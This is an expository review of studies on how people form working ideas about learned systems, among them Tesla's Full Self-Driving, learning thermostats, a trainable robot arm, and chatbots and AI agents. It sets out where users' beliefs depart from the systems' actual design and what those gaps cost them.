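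### Reading a model from what players do

Researchers can also rely less on what players say and use records of play as evidence of their mental models, as Villareale and Zhu (2021) propose in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*. They point out that interviews and surveys interrupt the player, and that thinking aloud captures only what the player is conscious of. But each move reflects what the player expects the AI to do at that moment.

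The researchers tried this with *Hey Robot*, a party game in which players must get a smart speaker to say a given word without saying it themselves. They recorded each question and the speaker's reply. For the word "flying", one player asked how a bird travels. After several failures, players seemed to realise that the speaker was picking out keywords, and they began to write questions like web searches. To get "Jurassic Park", one asked which film Richard Attenborough was in during the 1990s. The change in wording showed roughly when the players' understanding of the speaker had changed, even if no one said so.

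This preliminary study covered a single game session and relied partly on what players said. Villareale and Zhu analysed players' conversations between rounds to find out whom they blamed for failures. Players who blamed their own question tended to learn more about the speaker than those who blamed the speaker.

As with Ana's and Ben's ideas about CoinRun, ordinary play may not reveal which model a person has. Suppose the sugar factory has just produced 9,000 tons with 900 workers. A manager who knows the equation will hire 900 again, but so will one who thinks that 900 workers always make 9,000 tons and one who repeats whatever worked last time. If the factory has just produced 12,000 tons instead, the manager who knows the equation hires 1,000 or 1,100 workers, while the one who thinks 900 workers always make 9,000 tons hires 900. A manager who believes that fewer workers always means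 less sugar might cut the workforce to 600, which would drop output to the minimum.

### From a fixed equation to a learned agent

The factory has 12 possible outputs and one control, so a participant soon meets the same situation again. Someone using a chatbot or a driver-assistance system may never meet exactly the same situation twice, and would have to judge which past case is most similar. The experiments are also short, usually 60 to 80 turns. The correlations and scores therefore can't be used to estimate how many users of learned agents have skills they cannot describe, but they show that people can have such skills with a system much simpler than any of these agents.

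Users probably develop skill they can't describe more with some agents than with others. When the simulated person responded directly to what participants had just entered, they could answer questions about how its responses depended on their entries, and watching someone else do the task helped them later. Participants had trouble with these questions when the response was delayed, and people who had only watched someone run the sugar factory gained nothing from it. Interviews may therefore be more trustworthy when an agent reacts immediately and visibly to what the user does.

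Such skill may also be fragile. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, concludes that knowing which actions to take is less useful for new problems than knowing how a system is structured. Fum and Stocco's participants adapted to a new target, but the equation stayed the same. In a 1988 experiment that Dienes and Berry describe, Hayes and Broadbent changed the rule itself without warning, much as a software update might. The simulated person had been about two steps less friendly than the participant's input and became about two steps more friendly. The change disrupted people who had learned the delayed version but not those who had learned the direct one. A later study also found that people coped better with the change in the direct version, though the researchers thought the delayed version might simply be harder.

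## Driving systems, heating and robots: where users' models differ from the design

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Tesla updates the software periodically, so drivers have to relearn how it behaves. For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 people in North America who had used FSD for at least six months. Few had received any formal instruction. One learned from YouTube, another from a husband who had used it longer, and a third by letting the car drive and seeing what happened.

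Over time, some drivers learned which junctions and lane markings gave the car trouble. They took over when it did something they would not have done, such as closing to within about a foot of a slow truck or merging as other cars approached. One said that after an update "you had to restart each trust again" and relearn what the car could and could not do.

These drivers had working ideas about who was in control, what the car could detect, whether it was learning and where it would fail. People who live with learning thermostats or train robots form ideas about the same things, and those ideas often differ from what the designers intended. Some of these differences are harmless, while others waste money or make people less comfortable or less safe.

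### Which software the drivers were using

Interviews about FSD need a date because the system has changed so much. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that earlier versions contained thousands of lines of hand-written rules. In version 12, released in 2024, Tesla replaced the whole chain from camera images to steering and pedals with a single neural network. Engineers commonly train such a network to copy human drivers, then use reinforcement learning to improve how it handles rare and dangerous situations.

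Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed their participants between March and July 2024, close to this change. All but two had used FSD for two years or more, so they had formed many of their habits on the older software. Their remarks about the car's behaviour could describe either the older or the newer software.

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) is a larger interview study that covers only the older kind. It analysed what 103 Tesla users said about when and why they, or the car, switched the automation off. Most had used both FSD Beta, as Tesla then called it, and Autopilot, a simpler system meant mainly for highways.

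Both studies recruited largely through online Tesla communities, and 15 of the 17 drivers in the newer one used FSD for at least 90% of their driving, so neither study shows how common a belief is among ordinary owners. Complaints about particular manoeuvres may also be out of date, since version 14, in use in the United States by early 2026, is about 30 times larger than version 12. The interviews are more useful for understanding how drivers reason about a system they cannot inspect.

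### Who is in control

Tesla intends the driver to pick a destination and switch FSD on, and the car to do all the driving. Meanwhile, the driver is supposed to watch the road and stay ready to take over at once, and remains responsible for whatever happens.

The 17 drivers mostly understood this. One described having "almost 2 sets of drivers", because he had to watch both the traffic and the car. Another called it babysitting. A third said that no company or government would be liable for his safety. But drivers who knew they had to pay attention did not always do so. One admitted to falling asleep for a few seconds on the highway, and another said it was possible to zone out and forget about driving.

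In practice, the driver and FSD sometimes share control. Pressing the brake switches FSD off, but pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster while FSD keeps steering. Drivers in both studies tapped the accelerator when the car was slow to leave a stop sign. This works well if the junction is clear and the car has no reason to wait. But if the car has slowed for a cyclist the driver hasn't noticed, the same tap could cause a crash.

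Sometimes the car hands control back and the driver never finds out why. One man who worked nights described being on an empty freeway when a red steering wheel lit up with a message to take over immediately. Another driver drove manually for 30 seconds and switched the system on again at the next corner. That was reasonable even without a theory of the cause, provided the driver was ready to steer.

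Other road users can also be mistaken about who is driving. One FSD user felt ashamed when the car signalled and other drivers made room, but it then didn't need to change lanes. The user wanted a bumper sticker blaming a student driver. Even people who know the system is in use can find it hard to assign responsibility. Suryana (2025) found that how clear responsibility was depended partly on drivers' confidence and on whether they were using Autopilot or FSD Beta.

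People may not even know which of their own actions have an effect. In *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked ten people who had hardly ever played video games to think aloud while playing two simple ones in which software carried out some of the main character's actions. The software appears to have followed fixed rules, and the researchers mention no training, so the study is not direct evidence about learned agents. But the players could see only what the character did, as they would with a learned agent.

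One game was a version of rock, paper, scissors in which swords beat bombs, bombs beat darts, and darts beat swords. Pressing the space bar made the player's character, Emi, use a sword. Otherwise the software chose a bomb or a dart for her, and a thought bubble showed which one. The opponent revealed his weapon early enough for the player to respond.

One player decided that the B key produced bombs. She pressed it, Emi happened to use a bomb, and the player took this as confirmation. Five players thought at some point that Emi's thought bubble showed what the opponent would do. Another player concluded that pressing the space bar constantly would win every round, and often failed to notice when she lost.

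A calculation shows how many points a player could lose by holding these beliefs. Suppose the opponent uses each weapon equally often, the software gives Emi a bomb or a dart equally often, and the two choices are unrelated. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table gives the average total score over the 30 rounds that participants played.

| What the player believes | What the player does | Average total |
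|---|---|---|
| The true rules | Uses the sword when it gives a better result than the weapon in the bubble | 20 |
| B produces a bomb and D a dart | Uses the sword against bombs, and presses B or D otherwise | 15 |
| The bubble shows the opponent's weapon | Ignores the opponent and responds to the bubble | 0 |
| The space bar always wins | Always uses the sword | 0 |

The belief about the B and D keys does little harm because those keys do nothing. It matters only when the opponent has a sword and Emi is about to use a bomb. The player then presses D and loses, but could have tied by pressing the space bar. The other two false beliefs make the player ignore the opponent's weapon, which is the most useful information on the screen.

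In the second game, an explorer ran and jumped through caves by himself, and the space bar made him use whichever tool the software had selected. Several players believed they were making him jump. Two of them enjoyed it, and the mistake did them little harm. Another pressed the left or right side of the space bar to steer him, and kept hoping it worked because he sometimes went the way the player wanted. Players gave up these beliefs more easily when they stopped pressing for a while and watched what he did without their input.

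Nine of the ten players were confused at some point about who controlled what, yet all ten managed to play both games. Nine said they would rather have played without the automation. One of them had underestimated how much the automation was doing for her. When the researchers let her play the cave game without it, she could not get the explorer across the first platforms.

Thermostats can cause a slower version of this confusion. In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) lent 30 UK households one of three thermostat designs each for four weeks in early 2015. The price of heating changed every half hour. Each household had a £100 heating budget and kept whatever it did not spend. In one design, a temperature the user chose lasted for an hour while a countdown ran. The thermostat then went back to setting the temperature it had learned for the current price.

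Most users of this design thought that the thermostat went back to their previous setting. This mistake was close to harmless. They would have been right in effect if the price had not changed and the thermostat had learned little from the new setting. Otherwise the room would end up somewhat warmer or cooler than they expected, and they could change the setting again, as one woman sometimes did before the hour was up.

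### What the system senses

Tesla once used radar as well as cameras, but FSD now relies on cameras. One of the 17 drivers recalled a storm in which he could barely see through the windscreen, "but the car saw everything and drove perfectly". The car detected enough to follow the road on that drive, but it may not have encountered a stalled vehicle, so we can't tell whether it would have detected one. Nebot and Berrio Perez list bad weather among the conditions that degrade such systems' sensors, and many of the drivers in the older interviews switched the automation off in poor visibility. This driver came to no harm, but his conclusion could be dangerous if it led him to keep going in the next storm.

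Drivers had better grounds for thinking that the car sometimes noticed things before they did. One said it had reacted to a passing cyclist he had missed, and another said it slowed early for pedestrians. However, people are likely to overestimate this ability from memory, because they remember when the car reacts to someone they missed, but have nothing to remember when both they and the car miss a pedestrian who steps back in time.

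The car's mistakes are also harder to interpret when drivers believe its senses are better than their own. When FSD Beta jerked the steering wheel, one driver wondered whether a cat had run out, and worried about overcorrecting into another car. After a violent swerve, another driver saved the video to check for a person or animal and found neither. A driver who thinks the car sees better may take longer to correct a swerve than one who is sure it sees less well, because they may look for a reason first.

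In phantom braking, the car brakes hard for no visible reason. Some drivers blamed Tesla's removal of the radar. They could not test this explanation, but they didn't need to in order to reduce their risk. One stopped using the system for about a month, and another used it only when nobody was behind. The main danger was being hit from behind, so the second driver's precaution made sense whatever caused the braking.

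In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 users of the Nest thermostat from 19 American households in 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for about three weeks. The first version of the Nest had a motion sensor in its wall unit. If the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, a feature called Auto-Away reduced the heating or cooling. The designers wanted to avoid heating or cooling an empty house, but the device could detect only movement near the wall unit.

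One man was working at home when the temperature rose to about 80°F (27°C) because the thermostat's Auto-Away feature had come on. He turned the feature off, then walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. The walks were unnecessary but took little effort. Turning the feature off was more wasteful. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, but he still kept Auto-Away off because he expected it to fail again.

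The sensor could also fail to turn on Auto-Away when everyone was out, which wasted energy at least once in four of the ten diary households. One woman found that Auto-Away had not come on for several days during the hottest week, when nobody was at home. She stopped relying on it and set a schedule to keep the air conditioning off during the day, which solved her problem even though she had no explanation for the fault.

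### Whether it learns, and from what

Google tells new owners of its Nest thermostat to "just change the temperature whenever you like" during the first few days. The thermostat then makes a weekly schedule from those changes. According to a Nest white paper on energy savings, the learning greatly benefits people who "train the thermostat wisely". The two pieces of advice can conflict, because the thermostat also learns from changes an owner makes on a whim.

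Many of Yang and Newman's participants had expected the thermostat to work out a good schedule for them, and several were disappointed that it seemed only to memorise what they did. One man had turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat. The thermostat treated this as an everyday preference. He had been satisfied with it in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

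Another owner played with the dial constantly in the first week and ended up with a schedule that was "all over the map". He decided that the thermostat was copying him, so he deleted the schedule and started again, making no more than three changes a day. This was a crude account of how the thermostat learned, but he could act on it. It did not help him months later, when he deleted some temporary settings and the thermostat seemed to stop learning. He assumed this was his fault and entered the schedule by hand.

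Owners could not check such guesses because the makers had not published the details of the algorithm. One owner thought he had taught Auto-Away to stay off by pressing the button too often to tell it he was still at home. He later blamed the thermostat's position on the wall. These explanations called for different fixes, either pressing the button less or moving the thermostat.

Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said the learning worked badly. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or liked a steady temperature, so a thermostat that copied their settings would behave much like one that inferred their needs.

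Many owners also doubted that they were saving energy. One suspected that playing with the thermostat so much had cost him an extra $300. However, Kelsven and Weber's *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports that evaluations of smart thermostats consistently find savings, though much of this research does not look at how people use them. Nest later changed the learning method and estimated from simulations that the new one saved 23.1% on cooling and 19.5% on heating, both about six percentage points more than the old one. But real owners can behave differently from simulated ones. According to Alan and colleagues, a follow-up study by Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, found that people used the thermostat less actively over time and missed chances to save.

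The British trial used a different kind of learning. Two of its three designs learned how much warmth a household would give up when heating became expensive. The learned settings lay on a straight line:

temperature = a − b × price

Here, a sets the general level of warmth and b sets how strongly the household responds to price. If a household wants 21°C at 5 pence and 18°C at 35 pence, the line gives 20°C at 15 pence. It gives 20°C at both noon and midnight, because the program used only the chosen temperature and the price at the time.

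Most participants who had an opinion about what the system learned understood that it linked temperature to price. Some thought it learned what they wanted at particular times of day, so that a cool setting on Monday evening would lead to a cool Tuesday evening. This belief works as long as prices follow a daily pattern, because time of day then stands in for price, and one participant noticed that heating was cheaper before 7 a.m. It fails when prices are unusually low or high one evening.

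The mistake was more common among households whose design used the countdown. They spent £30 of their budget on average, compared with £55 in each of the other two groups. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers didn't compare people who made the mistake with people who didn't, but nothing suggests that the mistake cost households money.

Even people who understood the rule were sometimes uncomfortable. One woman correctly explained that the thermostat had learned her tolerance for high prices, but she still sometimes came home to a house that was too hot. Another guessed the rule correctly and complained that it didn't account for her wish for a cooler house at night. They needed a thermostat that learned something else, or an easy way to override this one. All three designs had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the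 thermostat learned, and participants used it for exceptions such as cold mornings. The man with the visiting daughter needed to mark a change as an exception, but the early Nest had no convenient way to do this.

Cars learn on yet another schedule. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how companies select useful recordings from customers' cars, including moments when the driver intervened, then retrain the network and send out a new version. One driver in the older interviews understood the practical side of this and saw no point in repeatedly testing FSD on the same roads, because without an update "it pretty much acts the same way". Another wished he could show his car how to back into the driveway and have it repeat the manoeuvre. One of the 17 drivers asked why people need a licence to drive but not "to teach an AI to drive a car".

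Tesla drivers' interventions, taken together, do help to train later versions of the software. But it would be dangerous for a driver to rely on this from one trip to the next, because someone who corrects the car at a junction on Monday and expects it to have learned by Tuesday will be less ready to correct it again.

In *What you need to know about a learning robot* (Beierling, Richter and colleagues, 2023), ten people without a technical background trained a robot arm to hit a ball into a miniature-golf hole in one stroke. The arm showed them two movements at a time, and they could mark either, both or neither as good. It learned only from these ratings. In outline, the learning method tries random variations of a movement and shifts the average movement towards the better-rated ones.

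The researchers compared the participants' ideas with written explanations from nine experts. Like the experts, the participants said the method involved randomness, adjustable parameters and some kind of input. They knew their ratings mattered but not how the method used them as a reward. They credited the robot with knowledge and thought it learned in a similar way to a person. None of them mentioned the average movement, which the method adjusts. They talked a lot about the ball, the cup, and the speed and height of the stroke, but they had no way to tell the robot that a stroke was too fast.

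Believing that the robot "knows" golf is harmless if the teacher still rates the better stroke higher. Beierling and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also used rewards to encourage a robot, and those rewards gave too much weight to whatever the robot had just done. A teacher who approves two bad strokes to encourage the golf robot gives it no information about which was less bad.

The researchers did not test whether people with a more accurate idea of how the robot worked trained it faster. They assumed that users might need to know any concept that at least two experts used and that came up at least three times in total, but someone might train the robot well without most of these concepts. Although the experts wrote for lay readers, nearly all of their explanations included terms that lay readers did not understand.

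### Where its competence ends

Nebot and Berrio Perez say that recent versions of FSD react best to what is close to the car and are weaker at planning ahead. The car may move into the correct lane too late for a turn, or obey a speed limit outside the hours when it applies. The designers expect the driver to step in to cover these weaknesses, which requires some idea of when the system is likely to fail.

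Drivers mostly learned this boundary place by place. One used FSD only in heavy traffic and on road trips. Another avoided city streets because the car made more bad decisions there, and a third switched it on for "a section of the road that I know it's good at". In the older interviews, one driver tried each new version on the same stretches of road. If it did something very bad on one of them a few times, he avoided using it there until the next update. Some drivers did not use the system in unfamiliar cities, or waited a few days to see what the roads were like.

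A list of safe places does not help with failures that are rare at any one place. One driver said that at a junction he had crossed a hundred times, the car had behaved the same way 98 times and then did something different "out of the blue". If the car does this at random in about 2 of every 100 crossings, someone who crosses the junction twice each working day has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no surprises in two weeks. This driver never fully trusted the car and stayed ready to take over, which was a better response than adding the junction to a list of safe places.

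Taking over early also keeps drivers from learning what the car can handle. Many of the drivers Nordhoff and De Winter studied took over before a manoeuvre because they expected the car to fail. One said he braked himself about 80% of the time when traffic ahead slowed quickly, although he was "pretty sure it would stop". Once he brakes, he cannot find out whether the car would have stopped. He may count more and more near-failures even if the car would have handled every case.

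A driver who underestimates the car's braking can still be right to take over early. Suppose that failing to take over when it matters is 10,000 times as bad as taking over unnecessarily. Taking over is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 1 in 10,000. Unnecessary takeovers are mostly an inconvenience, although a driver who takes over constantly will also benefit less from the system wherever it drives better than a person.

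Too much confidence is more dangerous, and good performance encourages it. *Tesla FSD Works Well Most of the Time* (Teague) describes a test by the firm AMCI Testing that covered more than 1,000 miles in a 2024 Tesla. The car drove almost flawlessly in most situations, so the drivers became more confident, and that confidence caused significant problems when something went wrong. Knowing about the risk may not be enough to avoid it. The driver quoted in the title of Nordhoff's 2024 study, *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, added that he used it too liberally.

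Drivers also cannot learn from their own experience whether the car is safer than they are. Tesla's figures for non-highway roads, which Nebot and Berrio Perez reproduce, show one major collision per 5.1 million miles with FSD on and one per 0.7 million for a general US benchmark. Most people who drive 10,000 such miles a year would go ten years without a major collision at either rate, about 98% of them at the first and 87% at the second.

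Those figures also describe the car and its supervising driver together, so they cannot show how the car would perform if the driver stopped paying attention. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that the apparent sevenfold advantage falls to about 1.7 times when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features, and that even this depends on who uses FSD and where. A driver can learn within weeks that the car changes lanes too late before a particular turn, but ordinary commuting covers too few miles to reveal a fault that causes one crash in several million miles.

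## Chatbots and AI agents: what users believe and how they get by

A chatbot accepts any request a person can type, from a recipe to a legal letter, and nearly always produces something. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that learned to continue text and that its makers then trained to follow instructions. Newer AI agents give such a model tools, so that it can also operate a web browser or create files. A driver can learn one junction at a time because a car only steers, accelerates and brakes. Users of chatbots and agents rarely know everything these systems can do, and they can infer little from success with one request about how a very different one will go.

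Users rely on working ideas about how to phrase a request and where the answer comes from. Researchers have mostly studied these ideas with models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may fail at different tasks, but how people reason about them probably changes more slowly.

### Handing over a first task

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people in the United States use an AI agent for the first time. Most were frequent chatbot users. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks and thought aloud while working. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The agents were Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which OpenAI has since built into ChatGPT. The interviewer did not explain how either one worked.

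The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and participants generally managed them. But many did not know how much to put in their first message, and one thought it had to be perfect. The researchers call this hesitation "prompt gambling" because people feared that a badly worded request would cause a lot of unnecessary work.

Some participants believed they had to give the agent one step at a time. They typed only the first step, the agent treated it as the whole job, and they felt trapped. They underestimated the agent, which could have planned the steps itself, and this made the task harder. Other participants wrote very detailed first messages, which took effort but did describe the whole job to the agent.

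Some participants revised their ideas about the agent after it did better than they expected, whereas players of the drawing game had mostly revised theirs after losing. One participant had expected to supply the source material for the slides, but the agent did the research and organised it. Another came to see the agent as something like an administrative assistant. Their new ideas covered only the task they had just tried.

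Participants learned less from failures. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people did not notice the problem. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Blaming the website was close to the truth, and trying another site would have been a sensible response, but someone who blamed their security settings might have weakened them without fixing the problem.

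Operator also prompted people to "take over" the browser to sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me". This misunderstanding hindered the task because Operator could not continue until they signed in.

Several participants thought starting again would be quicker than asking for changes. One had noticed that removing a block of text seemed to take longer than creating seven other slides. The researchers did not test whether restarting saved time, but a person can follow this rule without knowing why changes might be slower. Restarting loses little unless the first draft contained something worth keeping.

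People's ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood the agents. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, average ratings ranged from 70 to 91 across the combinations of agent and task. The researchers suggest that novelty may explain part of these high ratings.

### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

More experienced users worry instead about how to brief an AI that will work for hours or days without them. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals from their own institution to choose a project that would take several months. Each spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, in varying order. The researchers described the AI as competent and running on the best models then available (GPT-5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5).

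The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for a colleague. The researchers compare the briefs for colleagues to a compass, because they gave a direction and left the route open, and the briefs for the AI to railway tracks. One designer told the AI, but not his colleague, to report every day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next.

The researchers trace the difference to four beliefs about AI. The table's last column compares these beliefs with other evidence, mainly how Operator and Manus behaved in the study by Shome and colleagues.

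| Belief about the AI | What people wrote as a result | How well the belief fits |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the letter of an instruction and cannot judge what matters | Detailed steps and templates for the output | Partly. The agents treated a first step as the whole job, but one also did research that its user had not known to request |
| It keeps going when it should stop and ask | Compulsory check-ins | Well. One participant complained that the agent never asked how many beds they wanted |
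| It knows a great deal but may use the wrong part of it | Lists of approved sources | Well. Manus recommended courses that did not exist |
| Its time and attention are almost free | Huge amounts of background material, or several AIs competing on one task | Poorly for most people. Computing costs money, and a model can take in only so much text at once |

The belief that AI is nearly free, which one participant called her "flying car assumption", probably reflects where these people worked, since a large technology company was paying for the computing.

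Nobody gave the briefs to an AI, so the study cannot show whether the longer ones would have produced better work. The longer briefs may also have ruled out good ideas. The designer who demanded daily reports felt he had to add that the AI could otherwise explore freely, something he took for granted with a colleague.

Whether the extra writing is worthwhile depends on how much time a bad result would waste. Suppose ten more minutes of writing reduces the chance of a useless result from 30% to 10%. In a chat, where a useless reply wastes about two minutes, this saves 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes on average. On a job where a bad result wastes three hours, it saves 0.2 × 180 = 36 minutes. Believing that an AI needs everything spelled out can therefore waste time in a chat but save time on a long project, even if the belief is equally exaggerated in both cases.

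### How people think a chatbot finds its answers

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied 20 university students using Copilot, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The students had used other chatbots or voice assistants, but not Copilot. They researched the health effects of a cooking ingredient, then planned a day out with a museum and a restaurant.

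Nearly every student had a method for writing prompts, and the methods often conflicted. Some included as much detail as possible, believing that a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer. Others kept prompts short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. Still others wrote as if to a person. The researchers did not compare the results of these methods, so any of them could have worked well enough.

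Students often blamed their own wording when Copilot did not find what they wanted, which encouraged them to try again. Players of *Hey Robot* who blamed their questions tended to learn more about the smart speaker. But rewording a question cannot help if the information is missing from the sources.

A flexible system can accommodate more of its users' habits. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024) had 63 people ask about the rules for business travel. One system led everyone through a fixed series of questions, another answered each question immediately, and a third switched between these styles depending on how the user phrased a request. Users began with contradictory expectations, and the accuracy of these expectations affected their success. Conversations succeeded 44% of the time with the first system, 57% with the second and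 77% with the third. All three systems were far more limited than GPT-4, so the percentages don't indicate how well modern chatbots would do, but the results show that designers can sometimes adapt the system instead of correcting the user.

Copilot's users also had ideas about how it worked. The table considers the consequences of five of them.

| Belief | Does it match the design? | Effect on the task | Other effects |
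|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot searches the web and summarises the results | Closely | Suggests suitable questions | Makes some users look out for hidden advertising |
| It mostly chooses popular results | Unclear, since students meant different things by "popular" | Probably small | May make common claims seem more reliable than they are |
| The same question will get the same answer later, if the sources have not changed | No, because chance affects the model's output | Small for a single question | Users have no reason to ask twice as a check |
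| An answer with a link to a source needs no further checking | No | Saves time when the answer is right | Users miss mistakes |
| Copilot knows nothing about me unless I tell it | Partly, since it can also infer things | Encourages fuller requests | Users give away more personal information |

The search-engine idea was close to the truth because Copilot searched Microsoft's Bing and gave the results to the language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Students could also see messages that it was searching. But the idea leaves out the next step, in which the model writes the answer and can add its own mistakes.

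This matters most when people rely on links. Most students felt no need to open them. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a link trustworthy because it seemed to belong to a health service. With the interviewer's prompting, the student found that the link led to a course with "thyme" in its name, about talking to people in distress. The student still thought the answer sounded logical, but began to doubt it.

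When students did plan to check an answer, many would have used a search engine, which might have returned the same pages Copilot had used. Checking against those pages can reveal a claim that the model invented, but not a mistake in the pages.

### Where the data goes

A belief that makes no difference to the user's task can still affect their privacy. One of the Copilot students asked for halal restaurants, which was a good way to find lunch, but she didn't realise that the request could reveal her religion until the interviewer brought up privacy.

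Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States to start booking a hotel with two chatbots, using invented personal details. Google's Gemini (called Bard when the study began) used Google's hotel service, while ChatGPT used Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their data went.

The 21 participants drew Gemini in four ways. Nine thought it passed their details directly to the hotel service. Four thought it was only an interface to Google, and four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing. The other four believed Gemini did most of the work itself and exchanged data with Google. For ChatGPT, all 21 drew data going from the chatbot to Expedia and left out OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT.

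The researchers consider all of these pictures incomplete or inaccurate. None of the mistakes would stop anyone from booking a room, because the user types the same dates and name in every case. But someone who doesn't realize OpenAI is involved has no reason to ask what information the company keeps.

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT seemed simpler and that the familiar Expedia logo showed people where their data was going. But the nine people who thought Gemini passed their details straight to the hotel service drew the same kind of picture for both chatbots. Eight of them were concerned about Gemini and three about ChatGPT, so the picture alone cannot explain the difference. It may have had more to do with their opinions of Google, and with ChatGPT sending people to Expedia to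 finish the booking while Gemini appeared to complete it in the chat.

### Advice from other users

None of the Copilot students mentioned learning from chatbot makers' instructions. They relied mainly on trial and error, along with friends and social media. One had often searched online for prompts and had learned to tell ChatGPT to assume it was an expert before having it read a paper. Tips like this spread easily because people can copy them without knowing why they might work.

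*Evaluating What Others Say* (Do, Brachman and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some of the advice from other users is false. Its 39 online workers used a system that turns a sentence into an automated task, such as sending a Slack message whenever someone reports a fault. They had to guess which wording would work, as chatbot users do, although the system was not a chatbot. Eleven people read three comments from earlier users, some true and some false. Another 15 read comments and then tested each one with three sentences of their own. The remaining 13 practised without comments.

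One earlier user had claimed that the system worked best with sentences in the passive voice. Active and passive sentences worked equally well, so following this advice would do no harm. Trying only passive sentences would seem to confirm the claim, so a person would also have to try an active one to discover that it was false.

The researchers scored each participant's mental model of the system out of 7, before and after. The average rose from 4.51 to 4.99 among those who tested the comments and from 4.58 to 4.68 among those who practised, but fell from 4.83 to 4.66 among those who only read the comments. The testers improved significantly more than the readers. They also did best on a final task, with 80% succeeding compared with 64% of the readers and 54% of those who practised, but the groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance.

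Do and colleagues conclude that participants were good at telling true comments from false ones, but judging by their counts, participants seem to have mostly believed what they read. On first reading, they accepted 39 of the 44 true comments and 18 of the 34 false ones. Testing the comments led only four of the 15 participants to change any of their judgements, but it raised the group's average confidence from 5.3 to 6.0 out of 7. Participants then wrote 117 comments for future users, and the researchers judged 39 of them incorrect. A user can therefore test a false tip, still believe it, and pass it on with more confidence than before.

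### When a reply makes no sense

What users think a chatbot is matters most when it behaves strangely. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), 20 people used ChatGPT 3.5 and received meaningless replies to their requests. Those with a computing background or long experience of language models took these replies for errors, while novices thought the model was acting on its own. The novices' view of ChatGPT could change abruptly from something polite and soothing to an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity.

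Treating the reply as an error is closer to the truth than suspecting hostility, and it gives the user something to try next, such as asking again. A novice who suspects hostility can only become wary or stop using the system. Caution can be reasonable with an unreliable system, as it was for the chess players who suspected sabotage, but people who suspect hostility look for motives when they could be checking facts.

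Many people now take such failures more calmly. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) surveyed 63 students about hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. Most of the 152 comments collected described the mistakes or the subjects in which they occurred, though one student found a hallucination "quite creepy". Only 4% of the comments blamed the prompt, whereas the Copilot students often blamed their prompts while working. People may look for their own mistakes when they need an answer, but focus on the system's when surveyed about its errors.

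### Treating the system as a person

Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, consider an evolutionary reason why people see chatbots as human-like. Humans may have evolved to detect other agents too readily, because someone who hears leaves rustle is safer assuming that a lion is there. A chatbot gives much stronger cues than rustling leaves. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) attributes the human-like impression to both the system's behaviour and the user's perception.

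Thinking of an agent as human-like often helps users make good requests. Language models learned from human writing, so an explanation that would help a colleague will often help a model too. The participant who thought of an agent as an administrative assistant had good reason to give it a whole task, including the research.

Social habits may also affect whether people keep using a chatbot. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted greater use the following week better than success at any type of task did. The paper explains this partly by saying that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. But ChatGPT may have apologised mostly to students who bothered to correct it, and these students may already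 have been more committed to using it.

The comparison with a person fails in several situations that agent users met. Operator froze when it could not open a website, whereas a human assistant would normally say so. A person who can make seven slides can easily delete a paragraph from one, but an agent may not be able to. A colleague who cites a source has usually read it, but a chatbot's link may have nothing to do with its answer. One student who used Copilot treated the exchange like a conversation with "a person in front of me". This habit can help users explain a request, but it can also make it easy to forget that a company may store the conversation.

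In the interviews for *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), people who used chatbots for company often wavered between treating the AI as a partner and as "just a machine", and wondered whether its warmth was genuine. Being able to predict that a chatbot will reply kindly doesn't answer that question. A wrong answer may not spoil the conversation, but it could matter a great deal if the person bases life decisions on the relationship.

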